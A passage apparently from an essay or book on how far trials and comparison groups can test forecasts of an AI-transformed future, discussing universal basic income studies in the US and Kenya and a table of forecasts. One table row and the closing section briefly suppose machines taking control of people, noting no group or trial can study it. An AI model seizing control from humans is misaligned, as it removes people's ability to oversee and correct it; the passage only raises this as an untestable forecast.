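Prices and taxes don't change noticeably when a thousand people receive cash. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. Donors paid for the OpenResearch trial, but a national scheme would need taxes, which would leave some people worse off. If millions of people worked less, employers might raise wages and draw some of them back. Landlords might also raise rents. Vivalt and colleagues leave such effects to future research.

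An experiment in Kenya shows how to study some of the effects that cash payments have on a whole area. Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues (2022) followed a programme that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. It covered a larger share of villages in some areas than in others, so the researchers could measure its effects on everyone nearby. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, and neighbours who received nothing also became better off. But the money came from abroad, and the villages had shops and workers with time to spare. In a city with too few homes, the same payments might mostly raise rents.

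Participants also know that a trial will end. Someone who will need a job again in three years has good reason to keep the one they have. In the last year of the OpenResearch trial, recipients searched more for work. A permanent payment might therefore reduce work by more than the trial payments did, especially among young people who had never started a career.

Finally, people judge their lives partly by comparison with others. A household that earns $30,000 and receives another $12,000 overtakes many of its neighbours. If every household receives $12,000, none moves ahead of another. People can still use the money to repair the car or see a dentist, but they lose any pleasure that came from getting ahead. This is one reason to take seriously the LEAP panel's forecast that people in 2040 will be richer but hardly more satisfied.

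### Forecasts beyond work

The same method can be applied to other forecasts, with very different success.

| Forecast | Closest group or trial | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Machines become companions | People who already use them; trials lasting weeks | Effects over decades |
| Governments stop needing their citizens | Gulf states | Soldiers and police who are machines |
| People merge with machines | Patients with brain implants | Healthy people whose intelligence rises |
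| People live far longer | People over 100 | Long lives without frailty |
| Machines take control | None | Everything that depends on what the machines want |

A comparable group is useful only if it shares the feature that matters. Most people over 100 are frail and have outlived their friends, so we can't learn from them how a healthy person of 150 would feel about marriage or a career. Implant patients can at least show whether people come to regard a device as part of themselves.

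No one lives under superhuman machines, so researchers have no comparable group to study. Nor could they safely run a trial that put a thousand volunteers under such machines and ended after three years. Simulated agents can't supply the missing evidence, because a model of human ability can't show what a far more capable mind would do.

These studies are also limited, even for forecasts about friendship and work, because nearly everyone in them grew up expecting to earn a living and have human friends. Children who grow up with neither expectation may respond differently, and researchers will have to wait until those children are adults to find out.
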